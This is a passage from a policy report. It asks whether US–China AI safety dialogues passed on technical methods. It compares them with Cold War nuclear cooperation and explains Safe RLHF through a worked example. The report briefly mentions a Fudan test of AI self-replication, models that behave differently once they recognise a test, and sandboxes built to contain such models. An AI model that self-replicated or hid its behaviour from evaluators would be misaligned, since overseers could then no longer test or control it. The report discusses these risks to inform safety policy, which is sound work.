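Western researchers have worked on the subject, including Bucknall and colleagues, who had no co-authors at Chinese institutions. On this evidence, the Venice proposal has reached step 2, where both sides name a problem as worth working on.

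At the World AI Conference in 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory presented SafeWork-V1 under the title "Towards Formally Verifiable AI". The project applies formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what its specification requires, to code written by AI agents. The Venice group mostly meant something else by "verification", though the two can overlap. SafeWork-V1 could easily be mistaken for a follow-up to the group's work, but the shared word is not evidence of a link.

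The Venice proposal on emergencies was followed sooner by joint activity, or at least by activity that is easier to find. Concordia AI reports that in July 2025 it held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination with the Carnegie Endowment, two groups at Oxford and two Tsinghua institutes. A connection with Venice is plausible, since the head of the Carnegie Endowment and Xue Lan, the dean of one of the Tsinghua institutes, had both signed the Venice statement. But the workshop took place under the Chatham House rule, and planning who should call whom in a crisis is coordination between governments rather than a technique for making AI systems safer.

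If a proper search of grants and patents also found no joint verification work, that would count against the view that meetings matter most in this area. Two years may be too short for such work to appear, though. It could also mean that neither government wants to pay for a verification device, even if scientists can agree in a weekend that one is needed.

### Peking University's training method

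Chinese groups have safety methods that Western laboratories could use. One of the best known is Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University published in October 2023, the month of the Ditchley dialogue.

In ordinary RLHF, people compare two answers from a chatbot and choose the better one, so they have to weigh helpfulness against safety in a single judgement. A clear recipe for something dangerous is both very helpful and very harmful, and different raters will settle that conflict differently. The Peking group instead asked raters to judge separately which answer was more helpful and which was less harmful. They trained one model to predict helpfulness (the reward, R) and another to predict harm (the cost, C).

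They then trained the chatbot to get as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost below a limit, d. A standard way to solve such a problem is to maximise

R − λ(C − d)

where λ is the price of causing harm. The training program raises λ when the chatbot is over the limit and lowers it when the chatbot is under.

Suppose the cost limit is 0 and the chatbot can give one of two answers. Answer A has a reward of 8 and a cost of 3, and answer B has a reward of 5 and a cost of −1. If λ is 0.5, A scores 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 and B scores 5 + 0.5 = 5.5, so training favours A, the harmful answer. This keeps the cost above the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.75, training favours the safe answer. At λ = 1, for example, A scores 5 and B scores 6. Developers don't have to guess the right λ in advance, because training adjusts it.

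Safe RLHF is a complete safety method because the researchers released their code and another laboratory could run it. The code leaves out some tacit knowledge, such as how to train raters to separate harm from unhelpfulness, but a competent team could work that out.

In the same month, a group led from Peking University published *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which organises the field around robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethics. A survey helps foreign readers see what Chinese researchers consider important. It is not a method, and anyone who wanted to use a technique it describes would go to the paper that introduced it.

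It is still unclear how far laboratories outside China have used either work. *R²AI* (2025) cites Safe RLHF, along with the workshop paper by Clymer and colleagues, but a citation doesn't show that anyone trained a model with the method. Finding out would require searching foreign papers, model reports and code for training runs that separate reward from cost in this way. Even if that search found many, a dialogue would deserve little credit, because the paper and code were public before every meeting except the first.

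The organisers of the dialogues may help Chinese methods reach the United States indirectly. The Safe AI Forum publishes an English newsletter that covers, among other things, Chinese researchers' writing on alignment, robustness and evaluations, as its *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* explains. A few lines in a newsletter might be more useful than a signed statement to an American engineer who doesn't read Chinese or follow Chinese laboratories.

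### The Tsinghua seminar

There is no way to tell what anyone taught during the Safe AI Forum's visit to China in March 2026, although the joint seminar at Tsinghua's College of AI should make it the easiest case to trace. In its account, Tsinghua University names no method and only two participants, Fynn Heide and the college's dean, Andrew Yao.

Other stops on the trip offer some clues. On 6 March, Heide and his colleague Saad Siddiqui visited the Institute for AI International Governance, another part of the university. The institute's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026) reports that they met its two vice deans, a professor of public policy, and experts from CAICT and China's AI safety association. Four days later, the Safe AI Forum held a workshop at Fudan University with two Chinese research centres. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) reports that nearly twenty experts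 discussed how to govern AI at home and internationally.

Both meetings were about policy, which matched the visitors' backgrounds. Heide has a degree in politics, philosophy and economics and used to research Chinese technology policy, according to FAR.AI's profile, *Fynn Heide*. Siddiqui is also a policy researcher. The known members of the delegation were better placed to explain why a test matters than how to run it, though they may have brought engineers, and Yao's college has many people who could discuss a technical method in detail.

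University news pages are a poor source of technical content because they exist to record who visited whom. The slides from one talk could move this case from step 1 to step 3.

### How far each case got

In the table, "strong" credit means the authors name the meeting. "Weak" means the meeting came first or involved the same people, but open publication explains the result at least as well.

| Case | Furthest step with evidence | Credit to a meeting |
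|---|---|---|
| Shanghai framework and its test reports | Step 4: Chinese researchers ran British and American tools | Weak for the tools, which were public; moderate for the language of red lines |
| Framework for open-weight models | Step 2: shared priorities, plus comments from an American researcher; no record of which methods came up | Strong for workshops in Paris and Shanghai; none for IDAIS |
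| Fudan's self-replication test | Step 1: Western researchers cite the result as a reason for concern | Weak: the Beijing dialogue came first, but others were already studying the danger |
| Paper on AI systems that do AI research | Step 5, but for recommendations rather than a method | Strong for a Safe AI Forum workshop that built on the Beijing dialogue |
| Verification after Venice | Step 2: a shared research agenda; one limited search found no joint project | Moderate for the agenda |
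| Safe RLHF and the alignment survey | Not scored: foreign use still to be traced | Weak at best: both were public from October 2023 |
| Tsinghua seminar | Step 1: a discussion of safety issues, with no method named | The meeting took place, but there is no known transfer to credit |

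## Historical cases: nuclear safety and laboratory methods shared between rivals

The AI cases are recent, and much of the evidence needed to settle questions about them is in private notes. Scientists from rival countries were exchanging methods long before AI, and for some of those exchanges the archives are open and participants have described what happened. The clearest case concerns a small cylinder of sapphire, but most of the others concern nuclear weapons.

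### A lock for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States first wanted PALs for the weapons it had stationed across NATO Europe, because officials feared "an Ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to the National Security Archive. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy decided to buy PALs for all the weapons sent to NATO commands, including those in American hands.

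The Kennedy administration let Moscow know about the locks on American nuclear weapons because a Soviet weapon fired by a rogue officer would have been just as dangerous as an American one. John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks publicly at an arms-control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in December 1962. American scientists reportedly also raised the subject with Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings. The Americans explained the principle but kept the designs secret.

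The principle was probably enough, because early PALs were little more than combination locks, which engineers capable of building a hydrogen bomb could make. Those engineers might not have thought of putting a lock on a warhead, and a speech could give them the idea. They might also have worried that a lock would fail in a war, and the United States' decision to lock its own weapons helped address that concern. The Soviet Union later fitted locks too, but it had its own reasons for keeping commanders under tight control. The speech clearly reached step 3 of the scale, explaining a method to the other side, but it is uncertain whether it led to step 4, the other side using the method.

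China asked for help with permissive action links (PALs) in the early 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared giving away too much about American warheads. By then, engineers were building the locks deep inside the weapon to make them hard for a thief to bypass, so explaining a modern PAL meant explaining part of the weapon's design. Repeating the 1962 speech would have been safe but useless, since Chinese scientists could already read about the principle.

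### Ding's argument about simple and complex technology

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that a government may be unable to help a rival with safety even when it is willing to because it fears an accident more than a stronger opponent. The difficulty depends on how complex the technology is. A state can share a simple safety technology by disclosing that it exists and roughly how it works. Complex technology involves a good deal of tacit knowledge, so engineers from the two countries have to work together for a long time. They can hardly do this without learning about each other's weapons, and governments are unlikely to allow it unless the engineers already trust each other.

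He compares American dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, China in the 1990s, Russia from the 1990s and Pakistan after its 1998 nuclear tests. In the Soviet case, the United States only had to disclose information. American laboratories shared much more complex safety and security technology with Russia, and could build on contacts from the late 1980s. Contacts with Chinese laboratories were newer and soon broke down. The United States later gave Pakistan training and security equipment but withheld the locks themselves.

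Four cases are too few to separate the effect of trust from that of other differences. Russia in the 1990s was short of money, and the United States was frightened enough of nuclear material being stolen to pay for its protection. China had no comparable crisis and was a rising competitor. Money and fear could explain most of the difference even if trust had no effect.

Another claim in the argument, that written instructions aren't enough to pass on a complex method, doesn't depend on politics. The sapphire experiment is a better test of this claim because both groups wanted the method to be passed on and the Russians had already published it.

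### Twenty years of failed measurements

Physicists use the quality factor, or Q, to describe how slowly a vibrating object loses energy. A bell with a high Q rings for a long time. If an object vibrates f times a second, and the size of its vibration takes τ seconds to fall to about 37% of its starting value, then

Q = π × f × τ

Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported Q values up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. For a crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second, typical of the small samples, this gives a τ of about 53 minutes. The best value anyone else had measured was about 5 × 10⁷, which gives less than seven minutes. The difference mattered to people building gravitational-wave detectors, who needed mirrors made of a material with a very high Q.

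*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how no one in the West repeated the Russian result for about 20 years, though groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried. Their low readings didn't show that the Russians were wrong, because almost any mistake in this experiment lowers the result. The crystal hangs in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, and it stops ringing too soon if energy leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air. Hardly any mistake makes it ring too long. Still, some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures, and others wondered whether the Russians had better crystals.

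In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group then spent three weeks trying 20 different suspensions on a piece of sapphire Chekhov had left behind, but measured a Q no higher than about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had told them.

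That could have ended the collaboration, but the Glasgow physicists had watched him work and still believed him. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and in mid-June, after another week of work, the group measured a Q above 10⁸. By September, one of its members had reportedly repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

| | Glasgow's earlier practice | What the visitor did |
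|---|---|---|
| Thread | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk |
| Grease on the thread | Apiezon, a laboratory grease | Lard, or grease from his own skin |
| Length of suspension | About as long as in a full-size detector | As short as possible |
| Pumping out air before a run | About two and a half hours | About half as long, until the final measurement |
| Accepting a result | After a morning of similar readings | After days of tiny adjustments |

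Some of this was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues, published in English in 1985, mentioned pork fat and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. But a reader could easily take the drawing for a rough sketch, and the book couldn't show how much fat to use. One Glasgow physicist told Collins that he judged the amount by the band of grease left on the crystal. The group also found that some people's skin grease worked much better than others', so they recorded in the laboratory notebook whose grease they had used.

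The most valuable thing the group learned was to be patient, because the experiment could take days and physicists who expected it to take a morning would give up far too early. The visits also gave them enough confidence in the Russian result to keep trying.

Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for only part of the delay, since the Cold War and Russian poverty had also kept the groups apart. Visits weren't strictly necessary either. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had repeated the result independently with tungsten wire. Even so, the case supports Ding's claim about complex methods quite well. It also suggests how much contact may be needed. The scientists involved were already experts on the same apparatus, and they succeeded only on their third week-long visit, after months of work in between, which is far more contact than any dialogue on AI safety has offered.

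### From Pugwash to the seismic stations

The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, resemble IDAIS much more closely than the sapphire visits do, because senior scientists met privately and took their discussions back to their governments. Kraft and Sachse think the conferences had "a degree of success" in their first decade, and note that they were linked to the Nobel Peace Prize as early as the 1960s. Pugwash and its long-serving secretary general, Joseph Rotblat, won the prize in 1995.

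Pugwash mainly helped ideas move between the two sides. At a meeting in 1962, for example, Soviet and American scientists discussed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests without foreign inspectors living next to them. The Soviet government soon offered to accept a few on its territory. The two governments still disagreed over inspections, and their 1963 treaty left underground testing legal. American scientists didn't set up stations near the main Soviet test site until 1986.

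Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed the stations to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in July 1985, and the Reagan administration had replied that nobody could verify a test ban. Cochran wanted to show that seismologists could verify one.

Thomas Cochran had hardly any Soviet contacts. According to the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he asked Jeremy Stone, the head of the Federation of American Scientists, how to talk to Soviet scientists. Stone invited him to a meeting with a Soviet delegation, where Cochran also spoke to the physicist Frank von Hippel. Von Hippel then went to Moscow and persuaded Evgeny Velikhov, the academy's vice president, to hold a workshop. The project therefore relied on trust that other people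 had built, rather than on years of trust between its two leaders.

Cochran presented the plan in Moscow on 22 May 1986, and NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement six days later. Velikhov signed without all the permissions he needed and, according to Cochran, never got them. Cochran recalls in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. The first station opened on 9 July at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, and by the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. American and Soviet seismologists ran them together.

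The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that when the first team arrived, the Soviet government had not yet decided whether the Americans could record future tests, though Cochran expected it to let the instruments run. But after Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, a military official flew to each station before every test and sealed the equipment. Getting the team back afterwards took so long that the stations were off about half the time.

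They could still measure something useful. Seismologists estimate the size of a distant test from the strength of the waves it sends through the Earth, but the rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of a wave than the rock under Kazakhstan. A Soviet test therefore looks bigger than an American one of equal size. Suppose the measured magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in explosive yield, and the difference in rock adds 0.3. (These numbers are only illustrative.) An analyst who ignored the rock would overestimate the yield by a factor of

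10^(0.3 / 0.75) = 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5

A legal test of 100 kilotons would then look like 250, above the 150-kiloton limit the two countries had set in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. Cochran writes that this kind of error had led the US government to accuse the Soviet Union of cheating.

The new seismic stations in Kazakhstan could help correct estimates of Soviet test yields. A seismic wave loses as much energy travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it would going the other way, and the US government knew the yields of its own tests. Recording an American test in Kazakhstan therefore showed how much the route weakened a wave. The first results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

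The same project went badly in the United States. The Reagan administration would not let visiting Soviet seismologists go to the planned stations in Nevada unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the government's preferred measuring method. The visitors declined, so they could stay only seven days. The two teams met in California instead and chose the Nevada sites from slides, maps and rock samples. A Soviet delegation eventually visited Nevada.

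The seismic project shows that rivals can share fairly complex equipment in a few weeks. The Americans brought their own instruments and helped to run them, so the Soviet side didn't have to learn to build anything before the work could start. Because the project depended much more on permission than on teaching, its speed is weaker evidence against Ding's argument than it seems.

Methods could also pass from Soviet to American scientists. In 1989, Cochran and Velikhov arranged for scientists to test radiation detectors near a Soviet cruiser on the Black Sea. Cochran told the CNDSI Oral History Project that the best of the six experiments was probably a Soviet one, in which a helicopter flying alongside the ship detected plutonium in the ship's warheads but couldn't necessarily count them.

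### The official experiment of 1988

The US government preferred to measure yield with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a coaxial cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. The rate at which it shortens gives the yield, as Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, explained to the Nuclear Museum. Soviet experts objected that the result depends on the local rock and the exact position of the cable, and that a country that wanted to cheat could misreport both.

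In 1987, specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva, and their governments agreed to an experiment in which each country would explode a bomb at its own test site while both measured the yield. The US Air Force flew 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment to Kazakhstan, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. The Nevada test of this Joint Verification Experiment took place on 17 August 1988 and the Soviet one on 14 September. The two countries ratified the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990.

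The experiment was joint work in the full sense, step 5 of the scale, and the two sides shared both an instrument and a measurement. But Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

It is less clear how much the private project contributed. A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) calls the experiment an American initiative and says it showed that CORRTEX was effective. Jeffrey Hughes, who interviewed Cochran in 2026, described it as something of an outgrowth of the work with Velikhov. Both accounts could be partly right. The private project made verification a subject of active debate, but the official experiment promoted a rival method, the one the administration had used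 to keep Soviet seismologists away from the stations. Seismologists have told Cochran that their estimates proved more accurate than those from CORRTEX, but he doesn't know whether that is true.

### How much credit the scientists deserve

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Western scientists and their Soviet colleagues supplied Gorbachev with ideas and arguments for restraint, including on nuclear testing, and that the seismic project helped those who wanted to continue the Soviet moratorium. The centralised Soviet system made it hard for outsiders to get a hearing, but a leader who accepted their ideas could act on them quickly. In a Russian history of the seismic project, Amramina and Pilipenko similarly conclude that private organisations can sometimes achieve what politicians can't.

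Other scholars, including Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, put more weight on economic decline, which made the arms race increasingly hard for Moscow to afford. On that view, Gorbachev would have looked for a way out whoever was advising him, and the scientists mostly affected which one he took. The test ban gives the sceptics some support. The scientists showed that monitoring stations were practical, but Reagan never joined the moratorium, and Gorbachev ended it after 19 months.

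Both sides of this debate can accept that the instruments reached Kazakhstan. It is much easier to show that a seismometer crossed a border than that an argument changed a leader's mind. Similarly, it is much easier to show that the two countries shared an AI testing method than that a signed statement on AI influenced their leaders.

### Russian and Chinese laboratories in the 1990s

Mikhailov had first attended a presentation by Cochran at the Moscow workshop in 1986, when none of the Americans knew who he was. After the 1988 experiment, he attended workshops that NRDC and the Federation of American Scientists held with Soviet colleagues. At one of these, in Washington in October 1991, he met Thomas Neff, an American physicist with a plan to turn uranium from Soviet weapons into reactor fuel. Mikhailov became Russia's minister of atomic energy the next year. Under the agreement that followed,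 Russia converted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into fuel.

The weapons laboratories meanwhile began to work together directly. Much of this work involved protecting nuclear material from theft, for example with radiation detectors at doors and better inventories. Americans came to Russian sites to help install the systems. This was the sustained contact that Ding considers necessary. Cochran told the CNDSI Oral History Project that he and the other earlier organisers were "no longer needed" once Mikhailov and Hecker were inviting each other to their laboratories.

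American laboratories tried something similar with China in the mid-1990s, and in 1998 the two sides demonstrated ways to guard and track nuclear material at an institute near Beijing. In May 1999, a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing the designs of advanced American warheads, and the exchanges stopped. By then the government had dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, and it later charged him with 59 offences. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information, but prosecutors never showed that he had spied for China. The judge apologised for the conditions in which he had been held.

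The exchange programme had dealt with fairly safe topics, since better guards and inventories don't improve a warhead, but that did not protect it once Congress suspected Chinese scientists of stealing something else. Bucknall and colleagues' ratings of AI safety research, which consider how much a project itself might leak, would not capture this kind of danger.

Contact later resumed, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement at the centre. Experts still meet there unofficially, most recently in July 2026. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) argues that China has benefited immensely from American help with nuclear safety and security, and that the history shouldn't be reduced to a story of theft.

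### What crossed, and how AI differs

| Case | What moved | How |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive action links, 1962 | An idea | A public speech and informal conversations |
| Pugwash, from 1957 | Ideas | Repeated private meetings of senior scientists |
| Seismic stations, from 1986 | Instruments and measurements | Seismologists from both countries working at the stations |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | An instrument and a measurement | Weapons scientists at each other's test sites |
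| Sapphire, 1998–99 | Tacit knowledge of a measurement | Three week-long visits |
| US-Russian laboratories, 1990s | Equipment and working practices | Years of visits, with American money |
| US-Chinese laboratories, 1990s | Demonstrations of how to protect nuclear material | Laboratory exchanges, which ended in 1999 |

Rivals could share an idea through conversation alone, but when they shared an instrument or a difficult measurement, the people who used it nearly always travelled with it, and both sides had a definite task. Senior figures like Velikhov mattered because they could get permission for the work, but other people installed the seismometers. In the nuclear cases, governments could stop the work at any point by withholding a visa or sealing a station.

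AI safety methods should cross more easily in one respect, because a laboratory can download a test but not a correctly greased thread.

Tests for dangerous abilities probably most resemble the sapphire experiment. An unskilled tester is much more likely to underestimate what a model can do than to overestimate it, just as an unskilled physicist measures too low a Q. A laboratory that runs a public test for a morning and finds nothing alarming may be getting too low a result, as Glasgow did before the visits. A colleague who knows how much effort the test requires could correct that, though this is one of the riskier skills to share.

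Nuclear and AI safety secrets also have different owners. Kennedy's officials could disclose PALs because the government controlled the technology, while private companies hold many unpublished AI safety methods and would have to consider their competitors at home as well as abroad. But a company can publish a safety technique without waiting for a summit, and private groups can move fast, as NRDC did in 1986.

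RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two competing lessons from the PAL case. It suggests that the United States may be safer discussing risk-management protocols or incident reporting with China than cooperating on technical work, which could advance Chinese AI. But it also says that earlier engagement between technical experts can be critical to later cooperation. If Ding is right, talks limited to protocols would leave the two countries' engineers without the relationships they need to share anything complicated in an emergency.

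Building those relationships takes time, and AI methods quickly become outdated. Sapphire's Q was still worth measuring after 20 years, and the 1974 treaty still needed verifying in 1988. A test for AI-assisted hacking may be too easy for the newest models within a year, before the people who might share it have arranged a second visit. Personal contacts last longer. Mikhailov was useful to the Americans in 1991 partly because he had been involved since 1986. Regular exchanges between the same engineers would therefore make more sense than a visit to pass on one test.

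Researchers could also help each other repeat experiments without travelling. Collins suggests that scientists report how hard an experiment was, including how many attempts they needed before it first worked and how many they usually need now. Researchers who publish an AI safety test could likewise report how many versions of the instructions they tried and how long it took to get the model to show the capability being tested. Readers in another country would then know not to give up too early when repeating the test.

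## Testimony and government records: what participants report and what states took up

Thomas Cochran could talk freely about the seismic stations in Kazakhstan because 40 years had passed since he set them up. The people who attend dialogues on AI safety are still at work, and many probably hope to be invited again. Some teach at Chinese universities, whose presidents are generally Communist Party officials. For these reasons, and because some organisers apply the Chatham House rule, public accounts are likely to leave out the details that would show one side passing a method to the other.

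### What participants say

Kimmel, the former diplomat, asked two groups to score twelve possible topics for official AI talks. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and the other was six people involved in Track II dialogues on AI safety. They rated each topic from 1 to 5 twice, first for the chance that governments could make real progress on it and then for its importance.

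Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it was possible. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

This may mean that unofficial meetings go well and make people hopeful, or that hopeful people are more likely to attend. Both groups have an interest in the answer. Someone who gives up free time for unofficial talks would like to think the talks achieve something, and a diplomat whose own negotiations failed would like to think nobody could have done better. The samples are also so small that if one of the six Track II participants had scored a topic 2 instead of 5, the group's average would have fallen by half a point.

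The Chinese side of the unofficial talks includes Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has discussed AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, for years. Its deputy director, Xiao Qian, set out her hopes for official talks in May 2026, and Concordia AI's newsletter summarised them in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and preferred technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI systems, joint or parallel crisis simulations, and ways to communicate about incidents. She also wanted a dialogue on terminology, which suggests that the two sides still lacked shared definitions after years of talks.

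Neither Xiao nor Kimmel's respondents mention learning a method from the other side. This is weak evidence that they learned none, because Kimmel asked the respondents about topics for governments, and Xiao was writing about the future.

Participants who changed their minds are also hard to find, partly because the dialogues attract people who are already worried. Andrew Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing. He had convened the first dialogue nine months earlier, so the meetings can't have caused his worry. They may have made him more willing to voice it publicly in China, where doing so could be riskier for him than signing a statement in Oxfordshire.

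Contact hasn't ended the disagreement over open models either. At the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying publicly challenged Yoshua Bengio's warnings about them. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their faults are also easier to find.

### Criticisms and replies

One complaint is that the people who know how to test AI systems do not take part in the dialogues. At a Brookings discussion in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that technical exchanges between the two countries cover how to evaluate the risk of losing control of an AI system and how to test a model that may behave differently once it recognises a test, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He also asked how to build "sandboxes", sealed computer environments for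 testing, that would contain such models. These are questions for engineers, and only one hands-on safety researcher from the United States signed the Venice or Shanghai statements.

The organisers' guide by Guest and colleagues recommends technical sessions, and the Safe AI Forum has held separate workshops, including the one that led to the joint paper on AI systems that do AI research. Holding separate workshops seems better than adding engineers to a meeting where everyone is drafting a statement. Sheehan thinks technical exchanges could improve safety practices without requiring either country to accept binding limits.

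Many of the same people also keep taking part, and about two-thirds of the Shanghai signatories had signed before. They could end up agreeing among themselves without changing what anyone else does. The usual defence is that trust takes repeated contact, as it did in the sapphire experiment. Continuity may also help politically in China, because the same few senior people can bring a subject to the government's attention for years.

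The participants' ambitions differ widely. Kimmel criticises an American proposal called Plan A, under which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause the training of AI models by 2029. He says China appears to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating limits while it is behind, and he expects it to treat AI the same way. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it. He favours standards, principles and guidelines. Kyle Chan of Brookings would start even smaller, by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public.

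Chinese experts object more to the United States setting the rules alone than to exchanging methods. Cai Cuihong is deputy director of a Fudan University centre that took part in the Safe AI Forum's March 2026 workshop. Two months later, she wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" review or compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the United States. She also warned against using security as a reason to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. But her list of things to exchange includes methods for evaluating models, red-teaming them (attacking them to find weaknesses) and detecting deepfakes.

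IDAIS can partly answer this objection, since two of its four conveners are Chinese and about half of the signatories in Beijing and Shanghai worked in China. It is more vulnerable to the suspicion that American money comes with an American agenda. Other US policies add to that suspicion. Days before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

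American sceptics doubt that China would keep its promises. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the two governments agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement was short-lived, and neither side trusted the other to judge what a hacker had intended. Some critics add that Beijing benefits from long negotiations that change nothing. Kimmel accepts much of this, but recommends starting with exchanges of information that require little of either side and concern dangers to both countries. Kimmel would leave export controls to trade officials and accept that the two governments will never agree on censorship.

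The Venice group's answer to this doubt was verification. The doubt also applies more to promises than to methods. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a safety test, an American engineer can run it and see whether it works. She would want to check the code for backdoors, but she wouldn't have to rely on the laboratory's promises.

### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

The best-documented case of dialogue participants shaping an institution is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents to reconstruct its origins in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They are knowledgeable but not quite neutral, since Guest co-wrote the guide for organisers of dialogues and the head of the Carnegie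 Endowment, which published the study, signed the Venice statement.

Some Chinese scientists were already worried about catastrophic risks from AI in the late 2010s, before IDAIS began. In May 2023, several Chinese academics and business leaders signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In November 2023, a few weeks after the Ditchley dialogue, China took part in the British summit at Bletchley Park. The British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes there, which are government bodies that test AI models and study their dangers. According to Singer and colleagues, China's counterpart to these institutes has its origins in that summit.

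A Chinese AI safety institute took another 15 months to appear. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark prompted several Chinese panellists to speak enthusiastically about having one. The following month, the Communist Party's leaders set a goal to create a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and some claimed on their websites to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, mentioned a national research network on a slide at the United Nations that September.

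CnAISDA debuted at an event beside the Paris summit. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance hosted the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which co-hosted the Shanghai IDAIS meeting five months later. Fu Ying called CnAISDA China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Its English name places "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese.

CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and research groups under the industry ministry. Its main job is to represent China abroad. It doesn't test models itself, though some members do. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research team or budget. The British institute, by contrast, started with more than 100 staff and a budget of £50 million a year.

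Singer and colleagues profile four people who helped build it and connect two of them with IDAIS. Andrew Yao is one of its conveners, and Xue Lan, who leads the institute that co-hosted the Paris event, had signed two of its first three statements. Singer and colleagues connect Fu with Tsinghua's talks with American think tanks, and Zeng with the United Nations and the 2023 statement on extinction. Most of these people had influence before Ditchley, so IDAIS accounts for little of their access to officials. Xue, for example, had chaired an advisory body to the science ministry.

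China might well have set up a body like CnAISDA without IDAIS. Ten jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or an equivalent by the Paris summit, and Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions.

The scientists may have had more effect on CnAISDA's subject. When France and India announced their counterparts in January 2025, neither discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control, but CnAISDA's launch text mentions "catastrophic or existential risks". Officials who only wanted a seat at meetings could have chosen a less contentious subject, so the founders' concerns probably explain part of the difference. Singer and colleagues still describe the founders as a minority in Chinese AI policy, which is mostly about growth.

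CnAISDA could make it easier to share methods, because foreign institutes now know whom to contact. Its launch text also proposes exchanging research and technical tools. But the United States has put BAAI on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which makes it harder for BAAI to do technical work with American institutions. Singapore, by contrast, has worked with BAAI on red-teaming.

### The statements' demands in government texts

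If governments took ideas from the statements, some of the more distinctive demands should reappear in official language. A match is strong evidence of influence only if nobody in government was already saying the same thing.

| Demand in the statements | Closest wording in official or government-backed texts | Another possible source |
|---|---|---|
| A third of research spending on safety | CnAISDA's launch text encourages more spending, but gives no share | Anyone who works on safety would want more money |
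| Red lines | CnAISDA's launch text seeks a scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" | None as close, and Yao had helped to draw the Beijing red lines |
| Early-warning thresholds | The English version of the same text | Google DeepMind and Zhou Bowen had similar ideas before the Venice group |
| Human control | Xi Jinping's remarks at the White House, September 2026 | A Chinese ministry document of 2021 |
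| Emergency preparedness | The Politburo's study session on AI, April 2025 | A party decision of July 2024 |

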